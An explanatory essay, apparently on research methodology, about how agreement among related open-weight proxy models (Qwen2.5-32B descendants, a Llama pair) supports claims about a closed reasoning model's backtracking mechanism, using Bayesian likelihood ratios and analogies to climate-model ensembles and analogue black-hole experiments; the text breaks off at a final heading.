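# Agreement between open proxy models as evidence about the internals of an inaccessible model

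## An inaccessible model and its three open proxies

Interpretability research explains what a language model does by examining the numbers the network computes as it produces each word and finding which of them change the output when a researcher changes them. This requires the model's weights, the parameters learned in training. Some developers publish their weights, but the developers of the strongest reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, mostly do not. Researchers who want to explain a private model therefore often study open ones instead. When several open models contain the same mechanism, researchers may infer that the private model contains it too, but the strength of that inference depends on how closely the open models are related to one another and to the private one.

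Suppose a company sells access to a reasoning model through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends text back. This is the target model, the private model that the claim is about, and the researcher cannot inspect its weights. On hard problems the target backtracks, meaning it abandons a line of thought and tries another. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) treats a solution as a path through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and defines backtracking as a move from $s_i$ to an earlier state $s_j$, with $j < i$, from which the model then takes a different step. Noticing a mistake does not count as backtracking unless the model also does this.

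The researcher hypothesizes that the target's backtracking uses a mechanism its base model already had, rather than one that reasoning training built from nothing. The base model is the network after pretraining on text and before any training to follow instructions or reason at length.

The suspicion comes from a result on open models. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made from it. The reasoning model wrote solutions to a set of problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The team then ran both models over the same solutions and recorded their activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. They concentrated on a stretch 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack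 (a token is a word or a piece of one), which usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence. Subtracting one average from another gave a direction:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all sampled positions}}$$

Adding the base model's version of $v$ to the reasoning model's activations at layer 10 made the reasoning model backtrack more, by about as much as adding the version from its own activations. The two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction. Neither version made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues inferred that the base model already had the representation and that fine-tuning had repurposed it.

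### What the test needs and what an API returns

Interpretability researchers use probing to check whether some simple function of the activations, often a projection onto one direction, tracks a property such as "about to backtrack". In steering, they add a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations during a run and watch whether the behaviour changes; $v$ is an example of a steering vector. In ablation, they delete a direction or a component and check whether the behaviour weakens or vanishes. Steering can show that a direction is enough to bring the behaviour on, and ablation can show that the model relies on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to split activations into separately interpretable features, which helps when researchers don't know beforehand what direction to look for.

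All these methods require activations, and steering and ablation also require a way to change them during a run. The claim about the target is even harder to test because it concerns two models. To repeat the Llama experiment, the researcher would need access to the internals of both the target and its base model, and a company that sells access to the target has little reason to offer the base model.

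An API gives far less access. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose provider supplies internal states, and they rule out mechanistic interpretability of closed models altogether. Some providers return the probabilities of the tokens the model produced, but these tend to be unavailable when the model is reasoning, which is when they would be most useful. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message for the GPT-5 series according to which token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from GPT-5.1 with the reasoning effort set to "none", which doesn't help someone who wants to study the reasoning.

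If the company lets users see the reasoning, which some companies don't, the text can show that the target backtracks. It cannot show what mechanism causes the backtracking. Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise to the reasoning model's activations also raised the share of "Wait" in its output while the text stayed coherent, so quite different internal causes can produce much the same words. The text also comes from a whole product. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden system prompts, filters and undisclosed sampling settings among the things that may stand between the model and the user, and they note that providers change models without changing the name.

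### Three kinds of proxy and one family

So the researcher studies proxies, which are open-weight models used in place of the target. There are typically three: a base model, a distilled sibling, and an RL-trained model. The distilled sibling has learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, and it shares a base or a teacher with another proxy or with the target. The RL-trained model has been through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. It may have gone through a stage of imitation first.

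A real set of such models has grown up around Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with roughly 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team.

```
Qwen2.5-32B (base model)
 |
 |-- imitation only ------> DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B
 |
 |-- imitation, then RL --> QwQ-32B
 |
 '-- RL only -------------> Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B
```

All three reasoning models started from the same pretrained base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use the same classification of these models by training. They have also run interpretability experiments on all three.

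Qwen2.5-32B is the proxy for the target's base model. It bears on the first half of the claim, that the mechanism existed before anyone trained the target to reason. It is a loose proxy, because the target's developer probably pretrained a different network on different text.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stands in for whatever the target learned by imitation. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B for two to three epochs on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of which were reasoning problems with worked solutions (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). An intermediate, RL-trained version of DeepSeek's large model R1 wrote those solutions, and the team kept only the ones that reached the right answer. The distilled model received no RL of its own. Its starting weights therefore came from Qwen, while it learned its manner of reasoning from a model built on another base, DeepSeek-V3-Base.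 If it backtracks, it may be using mechanisms already present in Qwen2.5-32B, or ones it acquired in learning to reproduce R1's prose.

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B removes that ambiguity because it had no teacher. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, began RL directly on the base model with about 129,000 questions, mostly in mathematics. The reward was 1 for a final answer that matched the reference and 0 otherwise, so it did not directly reward backtracking or any other feature of the reasoning. This proxy represents what reward alone can bring out of a base model. It is also the easiest member of the family to reason about because the team released the code, data and weights.

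The growth of backtracking under RL need not count against the researcher's claim, because the representation behind it may be much older than the behavior. Guo and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training of R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained only with RL. The word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These counts show only when backtracking appeared in the text. In the Llama experiment, the base model already had the direction even though it did not backtrack.

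QwQ-32B was built on Qwen2.5-32B and combines the two kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Qwen's model card *QwQ-32B*. Alibaba Cloud (2025) adds that the rewards came from a general reward model and rule-based verifiers. Of the four, it is probably the closest to a commercial reasoning model, but its documentation is thin. NVIDIA's reference page *qwen / qwq-32b* lists the training dataset as "Unknown". When the user onekq asked on Hugging Face whether Qwen had trained the model from scratch, someone replied with a line from Qwen's blog saying that the RL began from "a cold-start checkpoint". Researchers can measure everything inside QwQ-32B because its weights are open, but they can't learn from the weights whose reasoning it imitated.

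### What remains unknown about the target

About the target she usually knows less than that, and the gaps fall just where she needs to decide which proxy resembles it.

She does not know the target's base model or size. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with its rivals in a table that lists 671 billion parameters for R1, with 37 billion active per token, but gives no counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1. A 32-billion-parameter proxy might represent the target well or poorly.

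She also doesn't know the order of its training stages. DeepSeek's two models show how much this can vary within a single company. R1-Zero went straight from DeepSeek-V3-Base to RL. R1 started from the same base but was first trained to imitate a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. It then went through a round of RL, a second and much larger round of imitation on the 800,000 examples, and another round of RL. Both models write long solutions in which they reconsider and try alternatives. Someone who used them only through an API would notice that R1-Zero tends to mix English and Chinese, but would struggle to work out how each was trained.

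The training data are the least clear part, because they can connect models that share no weights. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic text in the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base may have picked up knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek trained R1 from that base, then used R1's solutions to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If the target is an OpenAI model, the distilled model could therefore have learned indirectly from text written by the target or a close relative of it. Nobody outside the companies can say how strong such a link is, and it may well be negligible.

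### Real in the proxy, general in the class, true of the target

Cross-proxy agreement means that researchers have obtained the same interpretability result in two or more proxies. The term is uninformative unless they specify whether the results match in outputs, causal effects or internal representations. The two models in the Llama pair agree in their representations, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, but disagree in causal effects, because the vector that triggers backtracking in one does not trigger it in the other. This pattern is expected if training repurposed an old mechanism. A researcher who reported only that "both models have the backtracking direction" would omit the difference in causal effects.

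Agreement in outputs is also hard to measure, because research teams count different things. Ward and colleagues used "wait" and "hmm" as markers of backtracking. Hu and colleagues looked for five expressions of reflection, including "retry" and "alternatively", and DeepSeek's team used a list of ten words. Only "wait" appears on all three lists.

Even once the level is clear, people run together three claims that need different evidence.

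The most modest claim is that the result is real in the proxy. In the running example, this means that a direction taken from the base model's activations induces backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Controls and repetitions on that one model can establish this. Ward and colleagues compared their vector with random noise, the average activation, and vectors built from other kinds of reasoning step, and it had a clearly larger effect than any of them. They also found that the direction is present throughout the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and that backtracking sometimes occurs without it. They therefore take it to be one component of a mechanism that is otherwise unknown.

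A broader claim is that reasoning models made from a base model tend to backtrack using something the base model already represented. More runs on the same 8-billion-parameter model would not support this claim, however many there were. Ward and colleagues point out that they examined only one reasoning model and that a general claim would need evidence from other model families and sizes.

The researcher wanted a claim about the target. For that she needs a transfer step, the inference from "this holds for the class of models the proxies represent" to "this holds for the target". The probability that this inference is correct is separate from the probability that the general claim is correct. For example, a mechanism could be common among open reasoning models of moderate size but absent from a much larger one whose developer trained it in a different order.

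Agreement across the Qwen2.5-32B family supports these claims to very different degrees. If the same result turned up in the distilled sibling, QwQ-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, there would be little doubt that it was real in each. It would support the general claim less than three separate confirmations would, because a peculiarity of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining could appear in all of its descendants. That would be a correlated error, a mistaken result that several proxies share for the same reason. Adding the Llama model would help by bringing in a second base, but DeepSeek trained its Llama and Qwen versions on the same 800,000 examples, so those two proxies would still have a teacher in common. A fifth or sixth open model would do little to support the transfer step unless there were reason to think it resembled the target in a way the others did not.

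## How to calculate the weight of agreeing proxies

Suppose the steering result from the Llama experiment also held in all three reasoning models of the Qwen2.5-32B family, so that a direction from the base model's activations induced backtracking in the distilled sibling, in QwQ-32B and in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. Let $G$ be the general claim that reasoning models tend to backtrack using something already in their base model. The researcher can use Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much the results should change her probability for $G$. She needs a prior, which is her probability for $G$ before the experiments, and the probabilities that a proxy shows the result if $G$ is true and if $G$ is false.

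The worked calculation uses 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. These and all its other numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for backtracking, and a reader who finds them implausible can substitute others. The 0.9 is below 1 because a common mechanism can still be missing from a particular model, or an experiment can fail to detect it. The 0.3 is well above 0 because some models may have the mechanism even if most don't, and because experiments sometimes come out positive for the wrong reason.

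### Independent proxies

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For one agreeing proxy, it is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Bayes's theorem is simplest in terms of odds, where the new odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Ratios from several proxies multiply if the proxies are independent, which here means that once the researcher knows whether $G$ is true, one proxy's result doesn't help her predict another's. For three of them,

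$$\frac{P(\text{all three agree}\mid G)}{P(\text{all three agree}\mid \text{not } G)}=\frac{0.9^3}{0.3^3}=27.$$

A prior of 0.50 is odds of 1 to 1, so the new odds are 27 to 1 and the probability of $G$ is 0.96. A sceptic who began at 0.10 would end at 0.75.

### A base that fixes the results together

The three Qwen proxies are not independent. Let $c$ be the chance that their shared base fixes all the results at once, so that whatever happens in one happens in the rest. In that case the family behaves like a single proxy, and all of them show the result with probability 0.9 if $G$ is true and 0.3 if it is false. Otherwise they vary independently as before. For $n$ agreeing proxies the likelihood ratio becomes

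$$L(n,c)=\frac{0.9\,c+0.9^{\,n}(1-c)}{0.3\,c+0.3^{\,n}(1-c)}.$$

With $n=3$ and $c=0.2$, the top line is 0.763 and the bottom line is 0.082, which gives a ratio of about 9.4 and a probability for $G$ of 0.90. A one-in-five chance of a common cause has thus cut the ratio by about two-thirds from the original 27. The ratio falls because the bottom line rises. If $G$ is false, three independent proxies all show the result by accident only 2.7 percent of the time, whereas a shared base that fixes the results makes them all show it 30 percent of the time. The shared base therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the cases in which the proxies agree and $G$ is false. At $c=0.5$, the ratio is about 5.0 and the probability is 0.83.

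These ratios are easier to interpret as an effective number of proxies, which is the number of independent proxies that would give the same support. Each independent proxy multiplies the odds by 3, so the effective number is the $m$ for which $3^m=L$. Three related proxies give about as much support as two independent ones at $c=0.2$, and about as much as 1.5 at $c=0.5$.

It would be natural to expect that more relatives could make up the loss, slowly. They can't:

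| Agreeing proxies | Ratio if independent | Ratio at $c=0.2$ | Ratio at $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 27 | 9.4 | 4.98 |
| 4 | 81 | 10.6 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 243 | 10.5 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 | 4.16 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 4.6 | 3.41 |

At $c=0.5$ the ratio peaks near 5.05 with four proxies and then falls back towards 3. By the fourth proxy, accidental agreement among independent models contributes only 0.004 of the denominator's 0.154, so further proxies can barely reduce the denominator. The numerator keeps shrinking, because each independent proxy has a one-in-ten chance of missing the result even when $G$ is true. Ten independent proxies would then all show it only 35 percent of the time, and twenty only 12 percent. A long unanimous run is therefore evidence that the base fixed the results. Starting from even odds on $G$ and on a common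 cause, the probability of a common cause is 0.61 after three agreeing proxies, 0.77 after ten and 0.91 after twenty. If a researcher becomes certain of a common cause, the agreeing proxies count as one and the ratio is 3.

The ratio falls because a true $G$ produces the result in each model with a probability of only 0.9. If a true $G$ guaranteed the result in every model, the ratio at $c=0.5$ would rise towards 6.7 and level off.

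*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates similar curves for witnesses at a police line-up. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time, but in a badly run line-up witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt. If one line-up in a hundred is bad, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent. If only one in ten thousand is bad, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously. As witnesses are added, their curves eventually fall to even odds, because a bad line-up gives no information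 about guilt. The curve for the proxies doesn't fall as far, because a shared base that fixes the results still leaves the researcher with one informative proxy.

The all-or-nothing base is a simplification, and it has an absurd consequence when one proxy disagrees. If nine proxies out of ten showed the result and one did not, the exception would prove that the base had not fixed the results. The other nine would then count as independent, and the ratio would jump from about 4 to about 2,800. A real base probably influences its descendants' results without fully determining them, so one exception would only lower the estimate of that influence.

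Survey statisticians have a quicker way to discount related observations. When they interview several members of each household the answers resemble one another, so $n$ interviews are worth fewer than $n$. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between answers, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The term in the denominator is called the design effect. Three proxies with $\rho=0.5$ give 3/2 = 1.5, close to the 1.46 that the likelihood ratio gives before rounding. The results are close because, in the calculation above, the correlation between two proxies' results, once the truth of $G$ is fixed, is exactly $c$. For large families the two methods give different results. At $\rho=0.5$ the design-effect formula rises towards 2 effective proxies, while the likelihood ratio falls back to 1. Statisticians built the formula to describe the precision of an average, and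 it doesn't account for agreement that is suspiciously complete. This hardly matters for three or four proxies, and $\rho$ has the advantage that researchers can estimate it from data, as they have done for the errors in language models' answers. However, a correlation between answers may not match one between internal mechanisms.

### The transfer ceiling

So far the calculation has concerned only $G$, and the transfer step is still to come. Let $T$ be the claim that the target has the property. Suppose that the target has it with probability 0.7 if $G$ is true and 0.3 if $G$ is false. If the proxies' results bear on the target only through $G$, then

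$$P(T\mid \text{agreement})=0.7\,P(G\mid \text{agreement})+0.3\,\bigl(1-P(G\mid \text{agreement})\bigr).$$

The result is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3, so it can't exceed 0.7, even if $G$ is certain. Three independent proxies bring it to 0.69, three with $c=0.2$ to 0.66, and three with $c=0.5$ to 0.63. Going from independent proxies to $c=0.5$ reduces the ratio for $G$ from 27 to 5, but it lowers the result by only six percentage points.

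Even an unlimited number of independent proxies could multiply the odds on $T$ by no more than 7/3, or about 2.3. A single proxy multiplies the odds on $G$ by more than that. Evidence from the target itself has no such limit. If a behavioural test of the target had a likelihood ratio of 3 for $T$, and its result depended only on whether $T$ is true, it would raise the probability of $T$ from 0.63 to 0.84.

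Physicists have met the same limit with an even less accessible target. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes emit faint thermal radiation, which nobody has observed. Experimenters have instead built laboratory analogues, such as fluids that flow faster than sound and so trap sound waves much as a black hole traps light. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) asked whether radiation in such analogues could confirm radiation from real black holes. In their model, the counterpart of $G$ is the claim $X$ that physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation. If $X$ is true, both the laboratory model and the black-hole model are more likely to be right.

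They proved that a positive result in an analogue raises the probability of the black-hole claim as long as the prior of $X$ is neither 0 nor 1. Results from further analogues raise it again, but the total gain approaches a limit:

$$\Delta_{\text{sat}}=(1-x)(m_X-m_{\text{not }X}),$$

where $x$ is the prior of $X$, and $m_X$ and $m_{\text{not }X}$ are the probabilities of the target claim with $X$ true and with $X$ false. The researcher's numbers give $0.5\times(0.7-0.3)=0.2$. Added to her starting probability of 0.5 for $T$, this is the ceiling of 0.7 again. With the values that Dardashti and colleagues plotted, three or four successful analogues were enough to reach the limit when the prior of $X$ was above 0.5. They assumed that the analogues were independent given $X$, which seems reasonable for a water tank and a cloud of ultracold atoms. For three descendants of one base model it is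 doubtful, so the researcher would gain less than their curves suggest.

Another of their theorems shows that, if $X$ is more likely than not, the target claim gains more support from an analogue whose behaviour was uncertain beforehand than from one that physicists already understood well. By the same reasoning, if researchers choose a proxy they are almost sure will show the result, they learn little about the target when it does.

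A reply, *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), objects that the experiments confirm only the model of the laboratory system, and that the arguments for universality are supposed to extend the conclusion to black holes. This objection concerns the source of the inputs more than the mathematics, and it applies fully to language models. The researcher cannot learn whether 0.7 is right from any experiment on Qwen's descendants. She has to get that number from the little she knows about the target.

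### A base shared with the target

Relatedness among the proxies has counted against them so far. It counts in their favour when the target belongs to the family too.

If Alibaba had released QwQ-32B only through an API but disclosed its base model, QwQ-32B would be the target, and the researcher could study other models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Those proxies would be just as redundant with one another, so $c$ would still be 0.5. But they would resemble the target more closely, so she might reasonably raise the 0.7 to 0.9. Three agreeing proxies would then give $T$ a probability of 0.80. Three fully independent proxies with no tie to the target gave 0.69, so here agreement among the three redundant proxies is stronger evidence for $T$.

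Even 0.80 may be too low. Ordinarily, a peculiarity of Qwen's pretraining that appears in all the proxies is a correlated error about $G$. But if the target has the same base, it probably has the same peculiarity, in which case the claim about the target is true even though $G$ may be false. Suppose that the results are real in each proxy, and that whenever the base determines the proxies' results, it also determines the target's. After three agreements at $c=0.5$, there is a 0.61 probability that the base determined all the results, which makes $T$ certain, and a 0.39 probability that it did not, which leaves $T$ at its earlier probability of 0.69. The overall probability of $T$ is therefore 0.88. The probability of the general claim stays at 0.83, so the researcher should now be more confident about this one target than about reasoning models at large.

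Proxies can be related to each other or to the target, and a paper that reports only that its models are related doesn't show which applies. If only the proxies share a base model, $c$ rises and they become redundant, whereas if the target shares that base too, findings about the proxies are more likely to hold for the target. The same distinction applies to the models they were distilled from. Two proxies distilled from one outside model may both repeat that model's habits. A proxy distilled from the target's own reasoning has at least learned from the target, although it may reproduce the target's prose with a different mechanism.

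Results from a proxy support a claim about the target when they bear on an open question that has the same answer for both, such as whether their common base represents an upcoming backtrack. Dardashti and colleagues point out that shared background assumptions add no significant support if scientists are already confident in them. For example, the researcher knew before she started that the target and its proxies had all learned from large amounts of text, and the experiments do not make this any more certain.

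### Whether varied evidence is always stronger

In the calculation for $G$, independence always helped, as most scientists would expect. Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Parker, Lloyd, Dethier and Schupbach have argued over what it means for climate models. The thesis has exceptions, and whether they matter for proxies depends on how a shared source goes wrong.

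The first counterexamples in this line of work came from Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. They assumed that a reliable instrument always reports the truth and that an unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability $a$ whatever the truth is. Let $r$ be the chance that an instrument is reliable, and take $r=0.3$ and $a=0.2$. If the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, two positive reports from a single instrument have a likelihood ratio of

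$$\frac{0.3+0.7\times0.2^2}{0.7\times0.2^2}\approx 11.7,$$

while one positive report from each of two independent instruments gives $(0.44/0.14)^2\approx 9.9$. The single instrument does better because a randomizer that is usually negative would seldom come out positive twice running, so the repetition shows that the instrument probably works. In general, Bovens and Hartmann found, two instruments beat one on the same test only when $2(1-a)(1-r)<1$.

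Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to modelling unreliable sources as randomizers and treated them as systematically biased instead. Such a source always reports positive or always reports negative, so a second positive report from it adds nothing to the first. With the same numbers, and 0.2 now the chance that an unreliable source always reports positive, the ratio for the single instrument drops from 11.7 to 3.1, while the ratio for the two independent instruments is still 9.9. In this model, two fully independent sources always give stronger support than one. But when Claveau allowed for partly independent sources, a small increase in independence could weaken the support.

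At first these exceptions seemed harmless because they arose only when the sources were at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that this restriction disappears when the hypothesis is tested through its consequences. Proxy research has this structure because nobody observes $G$ directly. If $G$ is true, then with some probability QwQ-32B has the mechanism, and the researcher sees a report from an experiment on QwQ-32B.

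In one of their examples, the source is 75 percent likely to be reliable, and each consequence holds with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 0.67. Each consequence is improbable even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports in a row suggest that the source reports positive whatever the truth. The probability that it does so rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and to 0.67 after the second. If the second report had been about the same consequence, the probability of the hypothesis would have stayed at 0.79.

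When the reports share their reliability, testing one consequence twice beats testing two in 28 percent of the parameter combinations that the model allows. Claveau and Grenier warn against reading such shares as probabilities, and conclude that the thesis survives as a rule of thumb. They also give a condition that the researcher can check. When consequences are fully shared or fully separate, the reversal can occur only if a consequence is less likely to hold when the hypothesis is true than to fail when the hypothesis is false. If a proxy has the mechanism with probability 0.9 when $G$ is true and 0.3 when $G$ is false, these two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. The condition therefore fails, and a second proxy is better than a second run on the first. She should be more careful if the mechanism is so rare that even a true $G$ would put it in only a third of models. Claveau and Grenier also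 found numerical exceptions to this condition when consequences are partly dependent, as they probably are for models with a common base.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, answered part of this criticism by arguing that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways. He proposed a simpler measure under which the exceptions due to partial independence disappear. He did not claim to have vindicated the thesis, since Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples do not depend on degrees of independence. The drop from 0.79 to 0.67 does not depend on them either.

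*Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, uses a less idealised model. Reliable sources sometimes err, and biased sources report positive more often than they should, but not always. The thesis fails in this model too, but under a narrow condition. Two reports from one source are stronger evidence than reports from two independent sources exactly when a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than a reliable one, whatever the probability of bias. With the illustrative 0.9 and 0.3, an unbiased experiment has a ratio of 3. A biased experiment that found the result every time $G$ was true could exceed this only if it found the result in fewer than a third of the cases where $G$ was false, so the bias could raise the false positive rate only slightly above 0.30.

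The randomizer fits proxy models worst of these accounts of error, because open weights do not change between runs. A quirk that Qwen2.5-32B acquired in pretraining will be present in every run. Repeating the experiment on one descendant can average out sampling noise, but it cannot expose the quirk. Systematic bias fits much better. For proxies that share a base model, the best fit is probably a bias that influences results without fully determining them, because the descendants went through different training afterwards. On that assumption, the thesis has few exceptions, and a researcher is better off choosing a proxy from another family.

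A shared method can produce the same false result in every proxy, like Claveau's stuck instrument. Random noise alone raised the share of "Wait" in the Llama experiment, so a team that counted the word without a noise control could find a "backtracking direction" in every model it opened, whatever base the model came from. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that such an artefact produces the result in all three proxies whether or not $G$ is true, and that the proxies are otherwise independent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 27 to 9.8, about as far as it fell with a 20 percent chance that the base fixed the results. Using proxies from three unrelated families would not restore the ratio if the same team ran the same analysis on all of them.

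## Climate models: the dispute over agreement among related models

Climate scientists have been arguing about this kind of inference since the 1990s. A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Research centres around the world run dozens of them and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) draws on for its reports. Many of the models share code or descend from the same older model. Nobody can inspect the climate of 2100, so when all the models agree about it, scientists have to judge how strong that evidence is. Climate scientists writing at RealClimate (2018) warn that the agreement may reflect only an error the models share.

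### Measuring how closely the models are related

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used published literature to trace which climate models shared code, concentrating on the atmosphere. They covered 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar properties, including climate sensitivity, which is roughly the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide.

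An average that counts every model equally therefore gives large families too much influence. Kuma and colleagues proposed reducing this effect with weights based on family and on code ancestry. Their weighting partly reconciled the climate sensitivities of two successive rounds of CMIP, so some of the apparent change between the rounds probably came from differences in how many models each family contributed. The simplest scheme would give each family an equal share. If ten of twelve models came from one family and the other two came from separate families, each of the ten would count for a thirtieth of the average instead of a twelfth. Under the same scheme, the three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B would share the weight of one family.

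Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the models' errors instead. They checked 24 models' simulations of 1979 to 1999, from an earlier round called CMIP3, against observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. At each point on the map, a model's error was the simulated value minus the observed one, divided by the observed standard deviation. The error maps looked alike. For rainfall from December to February, each model's map had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.81 with the average error map of all 24. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern from each map to see whether the models were still related.

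They then estimated the effective number of models in two ways. The first starts from the correlations between every pair of error maps. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that table of correlations show how much of the variation lies along each separate pattern of error, and

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If all 24 maps were identical, only one eigenvalue would differ from zero and the result would be 1. If they were uncorrelated, all the eigenvalues would be equal and the result would be 24. The actual result, averaged over the 35 quantities, was about 7.5.

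In the second method, Pennell and Reichler listed the 24 models' errors at each point on the map and correlated the lists from points that were far apart. If the models were independent, these correlations would vary only by chance, and after a standard transformation their variance would be $1/(M-3)$ for $M$ models. A larger variance therefore means fewer effective models. A variance of 1/21 would indicate 24 effective models, but they found about nine, which corresponds to a variance of about 1/6.

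Both figures exclude the error that all the models share. With that error included, the first method gave only three to four effective models, which is the relevant figure for anyone worried that the models are all wrong in the same way.

Nine pairs of models were significantly similar, and all nine paired models from the same centre or models that shared code. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six of the models involved, the effective number of models rose by less than 10 percent. Shared ancestry therefore identifies the most similar pairs but explains little of the overall similarity, which may come from similar resolutions, numerical schemes and simplifications. Proxies with different base models likewise can't be assumed to be independent. A Qwen model and a Llama model share no weights, but their developers trained similar architectures on a lot of the same kind of text.

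The effective number of models also depends on how it is defined. If every pair of models has the same correlation $\rho$, the eigenvalue formula reduces to $M/(1+(M-1)\rho^2)$, whereas the design-effect formula has $\rho$ in place of $\rho^2$. For 24 models with $\rho=0.5$, the first formula gives 3.6 and the second gives 1.9. Neither number can simply be used as an exponent in a likelihood ratio.

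The researcher could correlate her proxies' results in the same way, but she could not calculate their errors. Pennell and Reichler could subtract observations of the real climate from their models' results, whereas an outsider has no observations of the target's internals. She can measure how similar the proxies are, but she can't tell whether they agree because they share an error or because they are all right about the target.

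### Parker's three arguments

In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) examined three arguments about what follows when models agree on a prediction. The first concludes that the prediction is probably true, the second that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, and the third that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She found that none of these arguments works for present-day climate models and hypotheses about the future that scientists still regard as open.

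The argument to truth assumes that at least one model in the set probably gives the right answer. If so, and all the models give the same answer, that answer is probably right. *Robustness of Climate Models* identifies two possible grounds for such an argument in Parker's work, the way the set was constructed and its past performance. Construction doesn't help, because CMIP takes the models that centres choose to submit, and nobody designed the collection to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate. Past performance doesn't help much, because few forecasts spanning many decades have been completed, and modellers have used some of the past observations to adjust their models. The researcher's proxies are also just the models that were available, and she has no record of how often open models have matched closed ones internally.

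Parker considered three arguments for having more confidence in a prediction when climate models agree on it. The Bayesian argument requires agreement to be more probable if the prediction is true than if it is false. She doubted that anyone could establish this when the models omit some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way. The second argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters, each more likely right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. But climate models are not independent, and their individual reliability on such questions is uncertain. The third argument treats the models as a sample of all plausible models, so that unanimity in the sample suggests near-unanimity in the population, but the sample isn't random.

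This last route works slightly better for proxies than for climate models. A climate model represents a climate, whereas a proxy is itself a trained language model and so belongs to the class that the researcher wants to generalize about. Finding a mechanism in three proxies can therefore show directly that it occurs in the class, but the three are still a poor sample of that class when they all come from one base model.

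According to the argument to security, a second model makes the evidence more secure if its result would still stand after an assumption behind the first model had failed. If climate models share a simplification, its failure could undermine all of them at once. This argument applies to proxies better than the other arguments do, because developers sometimes change one part of how a model is made and publish the method. If it turned out that the distilled sibling had merely copied a habit from R1's prose, a matching result in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B would still stand, because that model was trained without a teacher. A flaw in the shared method of analysis would still undermine both results.

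### How little independence is enough

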